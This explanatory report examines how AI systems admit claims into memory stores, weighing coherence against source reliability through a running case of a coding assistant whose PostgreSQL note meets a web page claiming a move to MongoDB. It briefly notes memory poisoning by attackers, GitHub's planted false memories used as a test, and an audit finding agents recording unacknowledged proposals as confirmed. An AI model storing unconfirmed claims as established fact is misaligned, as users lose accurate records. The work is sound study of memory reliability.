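# Coherence and source reliability as criteria for admitting claims into AI systems

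## What it means to admit a claim

Many AI systems store claims outside the current conversation and later retrieve them as facts. An engineer, or the language model itself, must decide which new claims to admit. The theory of knowledge offers two reasons to admit a claim: it fits what the system already holds, or its source has a good record.

For example, a coding assistant, in which a large language model (LLM) reads and edits the same software project over weeks or months, might have a note in its memory that the project's database is PostgreSQL. While looking for something else, it reads on a web page that the project has moved to MongoDB. Open-source projects do make such changes. *Analyzing the Adoption of Database Management Systems* (2026) lists, among other replacements, ModelDB's switch from SQLite to MongoDB and JMeter's from MySQL to PostgreSQL. Code written for one of the assistant's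 two candidate databases will fail on the other, because PostgreSQL keeps data in tables and takes queries in SQL, while MongoDB keeps documents and has its own query language. The assistant can replace the note, ignore the page, or set the new claim aside until more evidence turns up.

### Where the claims live

In this report, a store is any collection of claims that a system later treats as true. Admission is the decision to add a claim to the store. An admission rule is a procedure for admitting, deferring or refusing a claim based on its content, its source and what is already in the store.

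A knowledge graph is the most orderly kind of store. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of facts, each of which links two individuals by a relation. The assistant's note would become (project, uses database, PostgreSQL). The graph comes with an ontology, which is a vocabulary of classes and relations plus axioms about them. The paper's rule allows an update only if the graph and ontology remain consistent together. Whether the MongoDB claim breaks that rule depends on the axioms. If one axiom allows each project only one database, and another makes PostgreSQL and MongoDB distinct, the new fact cannot be added alongside the old one. Without those axioms, the graph can hold both facts.

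In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), admitting a claim means adding a document that contains it to a collection's index. When a question arrives, the system searches the collection and gives the model the passages it finds. Nobody has to break the document into single claims first, so an outdated setup guide and a new migration notice can remain in the same index for years, until a search returns only one of them.

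Another store is agent memory, which the agent writes for itself as it works. In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) contrast classical RAG, which draws on static sources, with agent memory, which keeps taking in information from the agent's own actions and their results, though they note that the boundary has blurred. The contrast still matters for admission because a person usually chose the documents in an index, whereas an agent's notes are often read only by the agent. Hu and colleagues also count what training has encoded in a model's weights as a form of memory. Weights are a store only in a loose sense, since the nearest thing to admission is choosing the training data, and no one can delete "PostgreSQL" from the weights as one deletes a line from a file.

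### Why admission matters more than one answer

If the assistant wrongly answers "MongoDB" in a chat, a developer corrects it before it affects later work. But once the assistant writes "MongoDB" into memory, next week's session starts from that note. The assistant adds a MongoDB driver to the project, drafts some queries, and records a summary of the work that mentions MongoDB again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this loop error reproduction. The agent acts on a mistaken rule and derives new rules from the records of those actions, and the new rules can contain the same mistake. Deleting the original rule leaves the records and the later rules in place.

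Their evidence for the loop itself is an association between earlier and later rules, which is only suggestive. They also tested a design that keeps the raw records of past tasks and discards any inferred guidance after each use. With the model Llama-4-Scout on a benchmark of simulated household tasks, this design succeeded on 54.7% of held-out tasks, compared with 42.7% for a memory of stored rules. It did not perform best in every combination of model and benchmark.

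A smaller experiment, in *Is this machine playing?* (2026), isolates the harm of a single false entry. Agents learned to build towers of blocks and kept text files of what they had learned. One agent had wrongly recorded that placing blocks does not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. The experimenters erased every mention of this belief from a copy of the agent and changed nothing else, and the copy's score for the tallest tower rose significantly. Erasing a useful technique from another agent's file had the opposite effect, so a rule that rejects too many claims also does harm. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) likewise states that an unsupported memory can introduce a false premise, and that rejecting a supported one can lose information that a later task needs.

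Even accurate memories do harm when an agent uses them where they don't apply. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 133 programming tasks that it mostly failed without memory. A memory system called A-Mem, filled from related earlier tasks, raised the share solved from 35.3% to 40.4%. This gain is the difference between 11.4 percentage points of new successes and 6.3 points of new failures. Chen and colleagues attribute the new failures mainly to agents that reused a memory without checking whether it applied.

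Writing a claim down can also change its standing. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an audit of two agents' long-term memories. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86 to 100% appeared as confirmed information. In the database case, "someone on the web writes that the project has moved" would become "the project uses MongoDB". This change removes the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it arrived. Tzitzikas and colleagues attach a source and a time to every memory item. The time also helps here, since "PostgreSQL in March" and "MongoDB in November" can both be true.

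### Who decides at present

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, call admission a poorly specified part of current agents. Their rule scores each candidate memory on five factors: expected usefulness, support in the conversation, novelty, recency and type of content. The system admits candidates that score above a threshold, and if one conflicts with an existing memory, it keeps whichever has the higher score.

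Applied to the database, that rule could go badly wrong. The recency score halves about every 69 hours, and "support" means overlap in wording with earlier turns of the conversation. A correct PostgreSQL note from last month might well score lower than a MongoDB claim that somebody pasted into the chat this morning. No term in the score depends on how often the page's author has been right, and the novelty term favours claims unlike those in the store. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the type of content had the largest effect. Removing it cut F1, a combined measure of wrong admissions and wrong refusals, from 0.583 to 0.476, while removing the support term cut it by only 0.015. The benchmark seems to reward keeping what later tasks will need, though, and later tasks can often draw on a claim about the database even if it is false.

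Another option is to ask a person. *MemoSync* (2026) describes a coding agent that proposes memories and writes them to the store only after the developer approves them. The developer probably knows whether a proposed memory is correct, but reviewing it takes their attention.

GitHub (2026) moved its Copilot assistant's main check on stored facts from when they are written to when they are used. An agent stores each fact with citations to specific lines of code, and a later agent is instructed to read those lines before relying on the fact. When GitHub's engineers planted false memories with irrelevant or nonexistent citations, the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the entries. Memories also expire after 28 days, according to GitHub's preview announcement (2026).

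This is a good answer when there is code to read. If the project's connection settings are in the repository, the assistant should read them and ignore the web page. But the settings may be on a server it cannot reach, or the maintainers may have decided on the move last week and changed nothing yet. Suppose the assistant has only its memory and the page.

### Fit and source

Coherence is the degree to which claims are consistent with, support or explain one another. Suppose the assistant's memory also records that the project's database changes are written in SQL and that a nightly job runs pg_dump, PostgreSQL's backup tool. These notes support the PostgreSQL note, and the MongoDB claim conflicts with all of them. If another note says that nobody has written any SQL for a month, a move to MongoDB would explain this, so the claim fits somewhat better, although the contradictions remain. A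 rule based on coherence admits a claim when it coheres well enough with those already stored.

A rule based on source reliability uses a source's track record, which is the share of its past claims of a stated kind that turned out true. The kind has to be stated because someone who is reliable about a project's database may be unreliable about its release dates. When there are several sources, it also matters whether their reports are independent. Two reports are independent if, given the truth of the matter, one does not make the other more likely. A page copied from another page is therefore not independent of it.

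Each criterion has a counterpart in a philosophical theory of justification, meaning a theory of what makes a belief reasonable to hold. Coherentism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* defines it, is the view that a belief is justified by its coherence with other beliefs. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified by being formed through a process that mostly yields true beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* classes reliabilism among theories on which the justifying facts can lie outside the believer's awareness. A software admission rule, however, can use a source's reliability only if someone has kept a record of it.

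The argument over admission concerns only whether a claim is justified. Coherentism about justification is easy to confuse with the coherence theory of truth, a much stronger doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* (1996) describes it as the view that the truth of a proposition "consists in its coherence with some specified set of propositions". If the specified set were the assistant's store, then "the database is PostgreSQL" would be true whenever it cohered with the rest of the store. A coherentist about justification can say that the store makes this belief reasonable but that the belief is false, because the project moved to another database on Tuesday.

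Few people want to use only coherence or only source reliability. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) recommends that a repeatedly confirmed fact be harder to overwrite than a statement made only once, especially when the challenge is weak or comes from an unreliable source. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each criterion.

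### One report from one source

Probability theory gives a simple way to put the two together. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, gives the odds after a report arrives:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if true) / P(report if false)

Fit mainly affects the prior odds, which are how likely the move was given everything in the store before the page turned up. The likelihood ratio depends on the source and measures how much more often such a report would appear if the move had happened than if it had not.

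Suppose that, given what is already in the store, a move has a prior probability of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that the source reports a move in 90% of the cases where there was one and in 10% of the cases where there was none. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the posterior odds are 9 to 19 and the probability of a move is 9/28, or about 0.32. That is about six times the prior probability, but PostgreSQL is still more likely.

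| Probability of a move before the report | How often the source is right | Probability after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99 in 100 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 9 in 10 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 19 in 20 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 99 in 100 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 9 in 10 | 0.90 |

Counting cases shows why the probability is only 0.32, which people often find too low for so good a source. Among 1,000 such projects, 50 have moved and 950 have not. The source correctly reports 45 of the moves but also reports moves for 95 projects that have not moved. Only 45 of its 140 reports of a move are therefore true, even though it is right about 900 of the 1,000 projects. This makes "right nine times in ten" an ambiguous description of a source. *Knowledge through social networks* compares a source to a new pregnancy test, whose makers try it on women who are pregnant and women who are not, and record the rates of true and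 false positives separately. Those two rates belong in the ratio. The share of past reports that came true already depends on how often projects move, so a designer who puts that share into the ratio counts the frequency of moves twice.

The figure also depends on assuming that every mistaken report names MongoDB. If the mistakes are spread evenly over five databases, the probability of a false report of MongoDB is 0.02, the ratio becomes 45, and the answer rises to 0.70. A designer who knows only a source's overall accuracy cannot choose between 0.32 and 0.70.

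Fit and source are also harder to separate than the formula suggests. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* sets out the Bayesian view that who makes a claim is itself evidence, in contrast to an older tradition that lists appeals to authority among the fallacies. Content is also evidence about the source, so a startling claim on an unfamiliar page is a reason to trust the page less. The prior depends on sources too. The PostgreSQL note, for example, may have come from the project's configuration or from another web page.

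Some coherentists would reject the whole calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that probability is the wrong framework for coherence. Thagard instead sorts claims into accepted and rejected in the way that respects as many relations of explanation and contradiction among them as possible. For a single report, the odds form is still the clearest way to see what each criterion contributes, though it presupposes the probabilistic framework that Thagard rejects.

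People who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about its inputs. The assistant may have derived the notes on SQL and pg_dump from one old setup guide, in which case their agreement adds little support for PostgreSQL. The source's 0.9 depends on someone having checked its earlier claims, and if they did so by comparing those claims with other sources, the track record also depends on agreement. How a language model treats the note and the page when nobody has given it a rule is a separate, empirical question. An attacker can write a claim to fit what is already in the store or plant one in a trusted source, and it is not obvious which is easier.

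Another position puts less weight on the moment of admission. A truth-maintenance system is software that records the reasons for each belief and withdraws the belief when its reasons fail. With this approach, the assistant could admit the MongoDB claim provisionally, record the web page as its reason, and withdraw the claim and everything derived from it if the page proved wrong. Whether a mistaken admission is then easy to correct depends on how completely the assistant has recorded what it built on the claim.

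## The case for admitting claims that fit

If a developer asks the assistant why it believes that the project uses PostgreSQL, it can point to the setup guide. The developer can then ask why anyone should believe the guide. The assistant can answer that the maintainers wrote it, but the developer can ask why anyone should believe them. Philosophers call this the regress of reasons. A chain of reasons can stop at beliefs that need no further support, go on forever, or return to a belief it has already used. Foundationalists defend the first option. Coherentists seem to be left with the third, which looks worthless. If the only reason to trust the guide is that it matches a note that came from the guide, the developer still has no good reason to believe it.

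Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in a 1985 book, held that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, rather than passing along a chain of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, a system is justified when it is coherent enough, and a single belief is justified only if it belongs to such a system and contributes to its coherence. Membership alone is not enough, because an otherwise coherent system may contain one belief that fits nothing else. An admission rule built on this idea would compare the coherence of the store with and without the new claim.

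### What makes a system coherent

BonJour gave five criteria:

1. A system is coherent only if it is logically consistent.
2. It is more coherent the more probabilistically consistent it is. Holding a claim while also rating it very unlikely counts against a system.
3. Inferential connections between beliefs add to coherence, in proportion to their number and strength.
4. Coherence falls to the extent that the system divides into parts with few connections between them.
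5. Unexplained anomalies reduce coherence.

The assistant's notes on PostgreSQL, SQL and pg_dump meet the third criterion well. If the project has only one database, adding the MongoDB claim to these notes violates the first criterion, consistency. Replacing the PostgreSQL note with the MongoDB claim restores consistency but makes the pg_dump job an anomaly. Rejecting the claim leaves a smaller anomaly, which is that the assistant cannot explain why somebody wrote the page.

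BonJour said little about how to weigh the criteria against one another. The third also favours large systems, because they have more room for connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests correcting for this by dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs. Even the demand for consistency is open to doubt. A historian who has checked every claim in a new book can still reasonably believe that the book contains a mistake somewhere, and those beliefs cannot all be true. Anyone who runs a store of ten thousand claims faces the same problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, BonJour responded in 1989 by no longer treating consistency as essential to coherence.

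### Meeting objections

In Keith Lehrer's version of coherentism, a person is justified in accepting a claim when they can use what they already accept to answer every objection an imagined critic raises. This test does not require a score for the whole system. Some objections contradict the claim directly, and others attack the person's ability to judge it. Someone who says they see a tree may have to answer both "you are hallucinating" and "you couldn't tell if you were".

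In the database case, a critic of the MongoDB claim could point to the pg_dump job, or could object that the page's author lacks the knowledge to make it. To answer the second objection, the assistant needs further claims, such as that the author maintains the project and announced its last two releases correctly. Those claims belong to the assistant's system of claims like any others, so a coherentist can give a source's record heavy weight once the assistant accepts it.

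A stronger argument holds that a source can count only through beliefs about it. The philosopher Donald Davidson wrote that "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". Foundationalists reply that an experience can make a belief probable without being a belief itself. This reply has less force for software, where a source's reliability affects admission only after someone has represented it, even if just as a whitelist. But the representation may be wrong. If the store lists a stranger's blog as the project's official site, Lehrer's test may admit whatever the blog's author writes. Lehrer accepts that, similarly, a person with false beliefs about their own reliability can keep what he calls personal justification but lacks knowledge.

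An engineer would also have to decide who plays the critic. A language model that thinks of few objections will admit a great deal.

### Coherence as an algorithm

Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence is definite enough to run on a computer. It rests on seven principles.

| Principle | Content | In the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Two claims cohere with each other equally | The PostgreSQL note and the pg_dump job support each other |
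| Explanation | A hypothesis coheres with what it explains and with hypotheses that help it do so; the more hypotheses needed, the weaker the coherence | PostgreSQL explains why the job runs pg_dump |
| Analogy | Similar hypotheses that explain similar evidence cohere | A sister project with the same backup job uses PostgreSQL |
| Data priority | Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own | The page does contain a sentence about a move |
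| Contradiction | Contradictory claims resist each other | The project's only database cannot be both |
| Competition | Rival explanations of the same thing resist each other, unless one explains the other or they work together | Either a move or a mix-up could explain the page |
| Acceptance | A claim's acceptability depends on its coherence with the rest of the system | The page alone does not settle the matter |

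*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) treats coherence among claims as an optimisation problem. Two claims that cohere are linked by a positive constraint, two that conflict are linked by a negative one, and every constraint has a weight. The claims are then split into an accepted set and a rejected set. A split satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both claims in the same set, and a negative constraint if it puts them in different sets. The best split maximises W, the total weight of the constraints it satisfies.

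Five claims are enough to run the method by hand:

- P: the project uses PostgreSQL.
- M: the project has moved to MongoDB.
- J: the nightly job runs pg_dump.
- S: the page contains a sentence reporting the move.
- X: the page's author confused the project with another one.

P explains J, and M and X each explain S, so there are three positive constraints. P contradicts M, and M competes with X, so there are two negative ones. Every constraint has a weight of 1. Five claims allow 32 splits, but Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, shortens such searches by considering only the splits that accept all the evidence. Here J and S are observations, so eight splits remain.

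| Accepted along with J and S | Constraints satisfied | W |
|---|---|---|
| P, X | P–J, X–S, P–M, M–X | 4 |
| M | M–S, P–M, M–X | 3 |
| P, M | P–J, M–S, M–X | 3 |
| M, X | M–S, X–S, P–M | 3 |
| P, M, X | P–J, M–S, X–S | 3 |
| P | P–J, P–M | 2 |
| X | X–S, M–X | 2 |
| Neither P, M nor X | None | 0 |

The assistant should keep its note and conclude that the author mixed up two projects. Now suppose the page is the project's own release notes. A mix-up is then a poor explanation of the sentence and a real move is a good one, so let X–S weigh 0.2 and M–S weigh 1.5. Let the two negative constraints weigh 2 each, so the algorithm does not accept rivals together. Accepting P and X now scores 5.2, and accepting M alone scores 5.5. The algorithm therefore admits the MongoDB claim and drops the old note, even though nothing now explains the backup job. Information about the source changed the result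 by changing the weights, and being there first did not protect the note.

The weak point is the source of the weights, which are invented here. In a working system, a person or program must supply them, along with the list of what explains what. Language models are an obvious candidate, and *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) benchmarks them on this task.

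The algorithm gives no answer when it has too little material. Poston models a single report from a witness about whom nothing is known. "The witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" explain the report equally well, and the two splits tie at 2. An assistant with an empty memory and one unfamiliar page is in the same position and should defer the claim. Poston argues that a second independent report breaks the tie, but this conclusion conflicts with several results in probability theory.

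Finding the best split is hard when the store is large. A hundred claims allow about 1.27 × 10³⁰ splits, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove the general problem NP-hard, so no fast method will solve every case unless a very widely held assumption in computer science is false. Approximations work well, however. One of theirs guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible W. Another uses a small neural network with one unit per claim, in which linked units simultaneously raise or lower each other's activation until the values settle. Thagard's program ECHO has used this method on cases from science and law with more than 150 propositions. Thagard and Verbeurgt also think the simultaneous adjustment answers the charge of circularity, since no claim has to be accepted before the others can be.

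They also describe a simpler method that takes claims one at a time, accepting or rejecting each according to which choice satisfies the most constraints so far. The result depends on the order of the claims, and accepting an early claim can lead the method to reject a better rival later. An agent that decides whether to keep each memory as it arrives, and never revisits the decision, works in much the same way.

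### Consistency checks in software

The software checks are narrower than either theory. The ontology rule of Tzitzikas and colleagues covers only the first of BonJour's criteria, consistency. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the beliefs that Joan is sitting, that 2 + 2 = 4 and that tomorrow is Wednesday are consistent but do not support one another. The rule will admit a false claim on a subject the store does not cover, and it will reject a true claim if the store already contains a false one that contradicts it. Tzitzikas and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not establish factual correctness, and they add a second rule, under which an agent retrieves fresh evidence whenever its confidence in a memory falls below a threshold.

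*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tests for support as well as contradiction. When an agent extracts a fact from a text, the gate prompts a language model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly a given context supports the fact. It admits the fact if the average is at least 0.7. Only the average matters, so five ratings of 0.8 count the same as five scattered ratings with that average, although the name suggests a check on whether the model's answers agree. Repeating the rating also added little on the paper's synthetic benchmark, where going from one rating to ten raised precision by at most 1.3 percentage points with any of four models.

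Whether the gate measures fit with the store depends on the context it uses. The gate is defined to score a fact against the text it came from, and it did so in the synthetic test. In two tests on long conversations, it instead used related entries retrieved from the agent's memory. The choice of context would probably decide whether the gate admits the database claim. "The project has moved to MongoDB" should score close to 1 against the page it came from and close to 0 against the assistant's notes.

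Half the candidate facts in each test were false. With the model Qwen2.5-32B, the gate cut the false share of admitted facts to 1.2% in the synthetic test and admitted every true one. Against memory it did much worse:

| Conversation test | False share of admitted facts | Share of true facts admitted |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo-Contam | 34.1% | 58% |
| MSC-Contam | 36.7% | 93% |

Zhang and Li had put the correct facts into memory, an advantage no agent has in ordinary use. A stronger model, Llama-3.3-70B, lowered the false share on LoCoMo-Contam to 19.0% and admitted 68% of the true facts.

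The rating scale seems to be one cause of the wrong refusals, because a score of 0 means either that the context contradicts the fact or that it gives no support. The gate refused a true statement that a man called Calvin had gone to a car show with his father, because the memory it retrieved did not state this directly. Most new information neither coheres with the existing context nor conflicts with it. The ontology rule admits such claims and the memory version of ConsistencyGate refuses them, so a designer who wants an admission rule based on fit has to risk either admitting false claims that contradict nothing or refusing true claims that lack support.

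### What fit offers a machine

A rule based on fit doesn't require a record of how reliable each source is. The pg_dump job is evidence against the MongoDB page even if nobody has ever rated the page's author. This matters for agents that read the open web, where many pages come from authors whose work the agents have never encountered and may not encounter again.

Checking whether claims fit can also catch errors from good sources. Zhang and Li give the example of an agent that reads that Alice graduated in 2012 and writes down 2015. The text's source may have an excellent track record, so checking the source wouldn't reveal the mistake, but comparing the note with the text would. Official documentation is sometimes wrong too, often because nobody has updated it, and a conflict with other stored claims may be the first sign.

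### Coherent but wrong

If the assistant's notes all come from one old setup guide, they can still support one another long after the project has changed. Philosophers call this general worry the isolation objection. Coherence is a relation among beliefs, so beliefs can cohere without any contact with the world they describe.

The alternative-systems objection goes further. For any coherent system, there could be another that is equally coherent and contradicts it. Under Thagard and Verbeurgt's definition, swapping the accepted and rejected sets of any split leaves W unchanged, because W depends only on which claims are in the same set. On coherence alone, the best split therefore always has a rival with the same score that reverses the verdict on every claim. In the first version of the database example, six of the 32 splits score 4. One of them accepts the move and rejects both the PostgreSQL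 note and the pg_dump job. The reverse split accepts the note but rejects the claim that the page contains the sentence, even though the assistant has just read it there.

Only one of the six accepts both observations, so any extra weight for accepting them makes it the sole winner. Data priority supplies that weight. Thagard and Verbeurgt distinguish it from foundationalism because an observation gets extra weight but can still be rejected if it fits badly with everything else. They defend the extra weight by pointing out that observation and experiment involve causal contact with the world. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly recommends connecting shared ontologies to tool outputs, observations, timestamps and provenance.

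BonJour, who later abandoned coherentism, replied by giving the same role to cognitively spontaneous beliefs. These arise in a person involuntarily and without inference, like the belief that there is a computer on the desk. For the assistant, the nearest equivalent is a command's output, because the assistant cannot choose what the output will be. BonJour did not want spontaneous beliefs to have credibility of their own, since that would concede the argument to foundationalism. Instead, the system must also contain the belief that spontaneous beliefs of various kinds are likely to be true. But an isolated store can contain such a belief too. For example, "Whatever the setup guide states is usually right" would fit perfectly among notes copied from the guide.

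Thagard's version avoids this difficulty by giving observations some credibility from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore classes it as weak foundationalism, the view that coherence can strengthen claims that already have some credibility of their own but cannot create credibility from nothing. This position is more workable for software, but it raises the question of reliability again, because observations deserve that initial credibility only if observations of their kind are usually right. Although the assistant can hardly be wrong that the page contains the sentence, it can easily be wrong that the project has moved, so a designer who treats both claims as data is choosing to trust web pages.

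Thagard (2006), in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge*, argues that coherence leads to at least approximate truth when the explanations describe mechanisms. The database case has such a mechanism, since pg_dump can back up only a PostgreSQL database. If the assistant sees that last night's job produced a new backup file, a PostgreSQL server was running then, whatever the setup guide or the web page contains. The project might still have moved to another database, with the old server left running for a few weeks in case something went wrong.

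## The case for admitting claims from reliable sources

Observations deserve the extra weight that Thagard gives them only if they are usually right, and reliabilists base their whole account of justification on that condition. Unlike coherentists, who have to argue that coherent beliefs tend to be true, reliabilists need no separate argument linking justification to truth, because a reliable process is by definition one that mostly yields true beliefs.

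The theory also stops the regress of reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* explains that a chain of reasons can end at a belief produced by a good process, even if the believer can't give a reason for it.

### Justification from a belief's history

Suppose Jones sees a blue jay in the yard but believes there is an animal there only because a notorious liar said so. The belief is unjustified, even though seeing the bird is excellent evidence for it. Goldman (1979) concluded from such cases, in *What Is Justified Belief?*, that justification depends on what causes a belief. Beliefs seem unjustified when they come from processes that often lead to error, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, and justified when they come from processes that mostly lead to truth, such as perception, memory and careful reasoning. More reliable processes also provide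 more justification, so a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards justifies a belief more than a glimpse from far away.

Goldman defines a process as a procedure that turns inputs into beliefs. It must be a repeatable type of procedure, because only a type can yield true beliefs at a certain rate, such as 80% of the time. Goldman sets no exact threshold for reliability but does not require perfection, so a justified belief can be false.

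The theory also leaves open whether reliability means the actual share of true beliefs a process produces or the share it would produce if it were used more. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of a man, blind from birth, who gains perfect sight through surgery, mistakes a stuffed cat for a live one and dies of fright. His eyesight was good even though the only belief he formed with it was false. A new source with one recorded mistake may likewise be good.

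### Memory and inference

Goldman calls a process belief-independent if it takes no beliefs as inputs. Perception is one example, and the assistant's reading of a command's output is another. Such a process justifies the beliefs it produces if enough of them are true.

Memory and inference are belief-dependent, meaning they start from other beliefs. They need only be conditionally reliable, which means that enough of their outputs are true when their inputs are true. Requiring them to produce mostly truths would be too strict, because even flawless reasoning can lead from a false premise to a false conclusion. The resulting belief is justified only if the input beliefs were justified too.

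Storing a claim accurately does not make it more justified. If an assistant guessed "MongoDB" and wrote it down, the guess is no more justified after a database has returned it perfectly for a year. A faithful summary of bad notes adds no justification either. Goldman considers a person who reasons soundly from beliefs that include some unjustified ones. He grants that the last step is sound, but knowledge requires the belief's whole history to be sound.

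A further problem, which Goldman admits in a footnote, is that a long chain of reliable steps can be unreliable as a whole. Suppose an agent extracts a claim, summarises it, draws an inference and so on, and each step preserves truth 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that ten steps all go right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. After fourteen steps it is below one half. Goldman replies that people formed the ordinary notion of justification without noticing this problem, and that a stricter theory could correct for it. A designer needs the stricter theory, perhaps with a rule that trust in a claim falls with each step away from its source.

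Two stores with the same contents can therefore differ in justification if one team checked its claims and the other guessed. A coherentist who looks only at the present contents would have to rate them equally. Goldman also holds that a belief can stay justified after the believer has forgotten the evidence for it. That may be right about people, but a designer who inherits a store without provenance records cannot tell which of its claims have a good history.

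A reliably formed belief can still be unjustified if the believer ignores contrary evidence. Goldman imagines that Jones's parents, whom Jones has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that his memories of being seven are almost all mistaken. Jones goes on believing the memories, which are accurate. To explain why these beliefs seem unjustified, Goldman adds the condition that no other reliable process was available that would have led the person to drop the belief. Recalling evidence one already has counts as an available process, but gathering new evidence generally does not.

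This condition requires the assistant to make only a limited coherence check. Before admitting the MongoDB claim from a good source, it should search its memory and find the note about pg_dump, but it doesn't need to search the web.

### From processes to speakers

Goldman's theory does not lead directly to a rule about sources. It covers only processes inside the believer's head, and the page's author is outside the assistant. Goldman also suggests that the relevant processes should accept inputs with any content. This requirement would exclude "believe whatever the Pope asserts" and presumably "believe whatever the release notes state".

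The philosopher Sanford Goldberg extends the theory to speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a case in which someone forms a belief by a process that falls just short of the reliability threshold, then passes it on to a listener. Goldberg argues that the listener's belief is also unjustified, even if the listener handled the report properly.

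Philosophers call what people tell us testimony. David Hume wrote that there is "no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). Hume and his successors, called reductionists, hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not themselves rest on testimony.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes two versions of reductionism, the view that people need evidence of reliability before they accept testimony. Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Nobody has checked enough facts themselves to have this evidence, and anyone who relies on Bill to confirm what Alice said then needs evidence that Bill is reliable. Elizabeth Fricker objects that testimony is too varied to have one level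 of reliability. For example, friends are usually right about which music they like but less often right about politics. Local reductionists, including Fricker, therefore require reasons to trust the particular speaker on the particular occasion. Critics reply that small children learn from their parents without such reasons, and that a traveller can reasonably accept directions from a stranger.

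Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic of Hume, argued that a listener may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt, because people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe what they hear and to sense when someone is untrustworthy. C. A. J. Coady, a more recent defender of this view, treats testimony as a basic source of knowledge, much like perception and memory, as Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* describes. Opponents object that this permits gullibility, because a reader with no reason to doubt an anonymous blog could believe it without having any reason to do so.

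A designer must likewise choose whether to refuse or admit unknown sources by default. Reid's argument gives little support for admitting them because it relies on human dispositions. A web page's author may lack those dispositions, and the assistant may not share the human sense of when to be suspicious. But a strict reductionist rule would leave a new assistant unable to learn anything from documents.

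Fricker's compromise exempts young children from the requirement and applies it to adults. Similarly, a designer could give a new assistant a short list of trusted sources and require evidence for any others. The list is itself testimony from the designer, so the assistant meets Hume's condition only if the designer's checks count.

Trusting sources by default does not help when they disagree. The setup guide and the web page may each deserve trust, but they cannot both be right about the project's only database.

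### Choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice who cannot judge the subject itself can choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice may have five kinds of evidence:

1. The experts' arguments. A novice can rarely check the premises but may notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other does not. Fluency is a weaker sign, because skilled debaters have it too.
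2. Agreement from other experts. A follower who would repeat a guru's opinion just as readily if it were false adds no evidence to the guru's own.
3. Other experts' assessments of the two rivals, including formal qualifications.
4. Interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.
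5. Track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, though it is not obvious how a novice could score an expert's past answers. A novice can score some of them because some questions become easier to answer with time. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day can see the answer. Similarly, the assistant may be unable to tell now whether the project is moving to MongoDB, but in three months it may be able to read the new connection settings. If it logs the page's claim today, it can score the author then.

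*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* accepts that novices do badly at judging the disputed question themselves, but doubts that they reliably reach a better justified judgment by assessing the experts. This doubt seems most serious for cues that a novice must interpret on the spot, such as an author's confident tone. Goldman concedes that a juror cannot collect track records during a trial. But software can easily log every source it reads, although many claims never become easy to check. For those claims, truth discovery methods estimate accuracy from agreement among sources.

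### Which record counts?

A particular belief is formed only once, so its formation has a truth ratio only as an instance of a type, and it belongs to many types. *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson 2011) gives the example of Jones, who reads in the local newspaper that he has won the lottery and believes it. Reading the local newspaper is probably a reliable process. Reading in general may not be, and "Jones coming to believe this on this occasion" is perfectly reliable if he won and perfectly unreliable if he did not. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right type the generality problem. If types are very narrow, every true belief is justified, while very broad types give careful and careless beliefs the same rating.

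The database case has the same problem. Suppose the page is on a community wiki, and the assistant received its claim through another agent's summary. The records below are invented.

| Past claims counted | True, of those checked | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the wiki | 1,400 of 2,000 | 70% |
| This author's claims | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| The wiki's claims about database moves | 20 of 50 | 40% |
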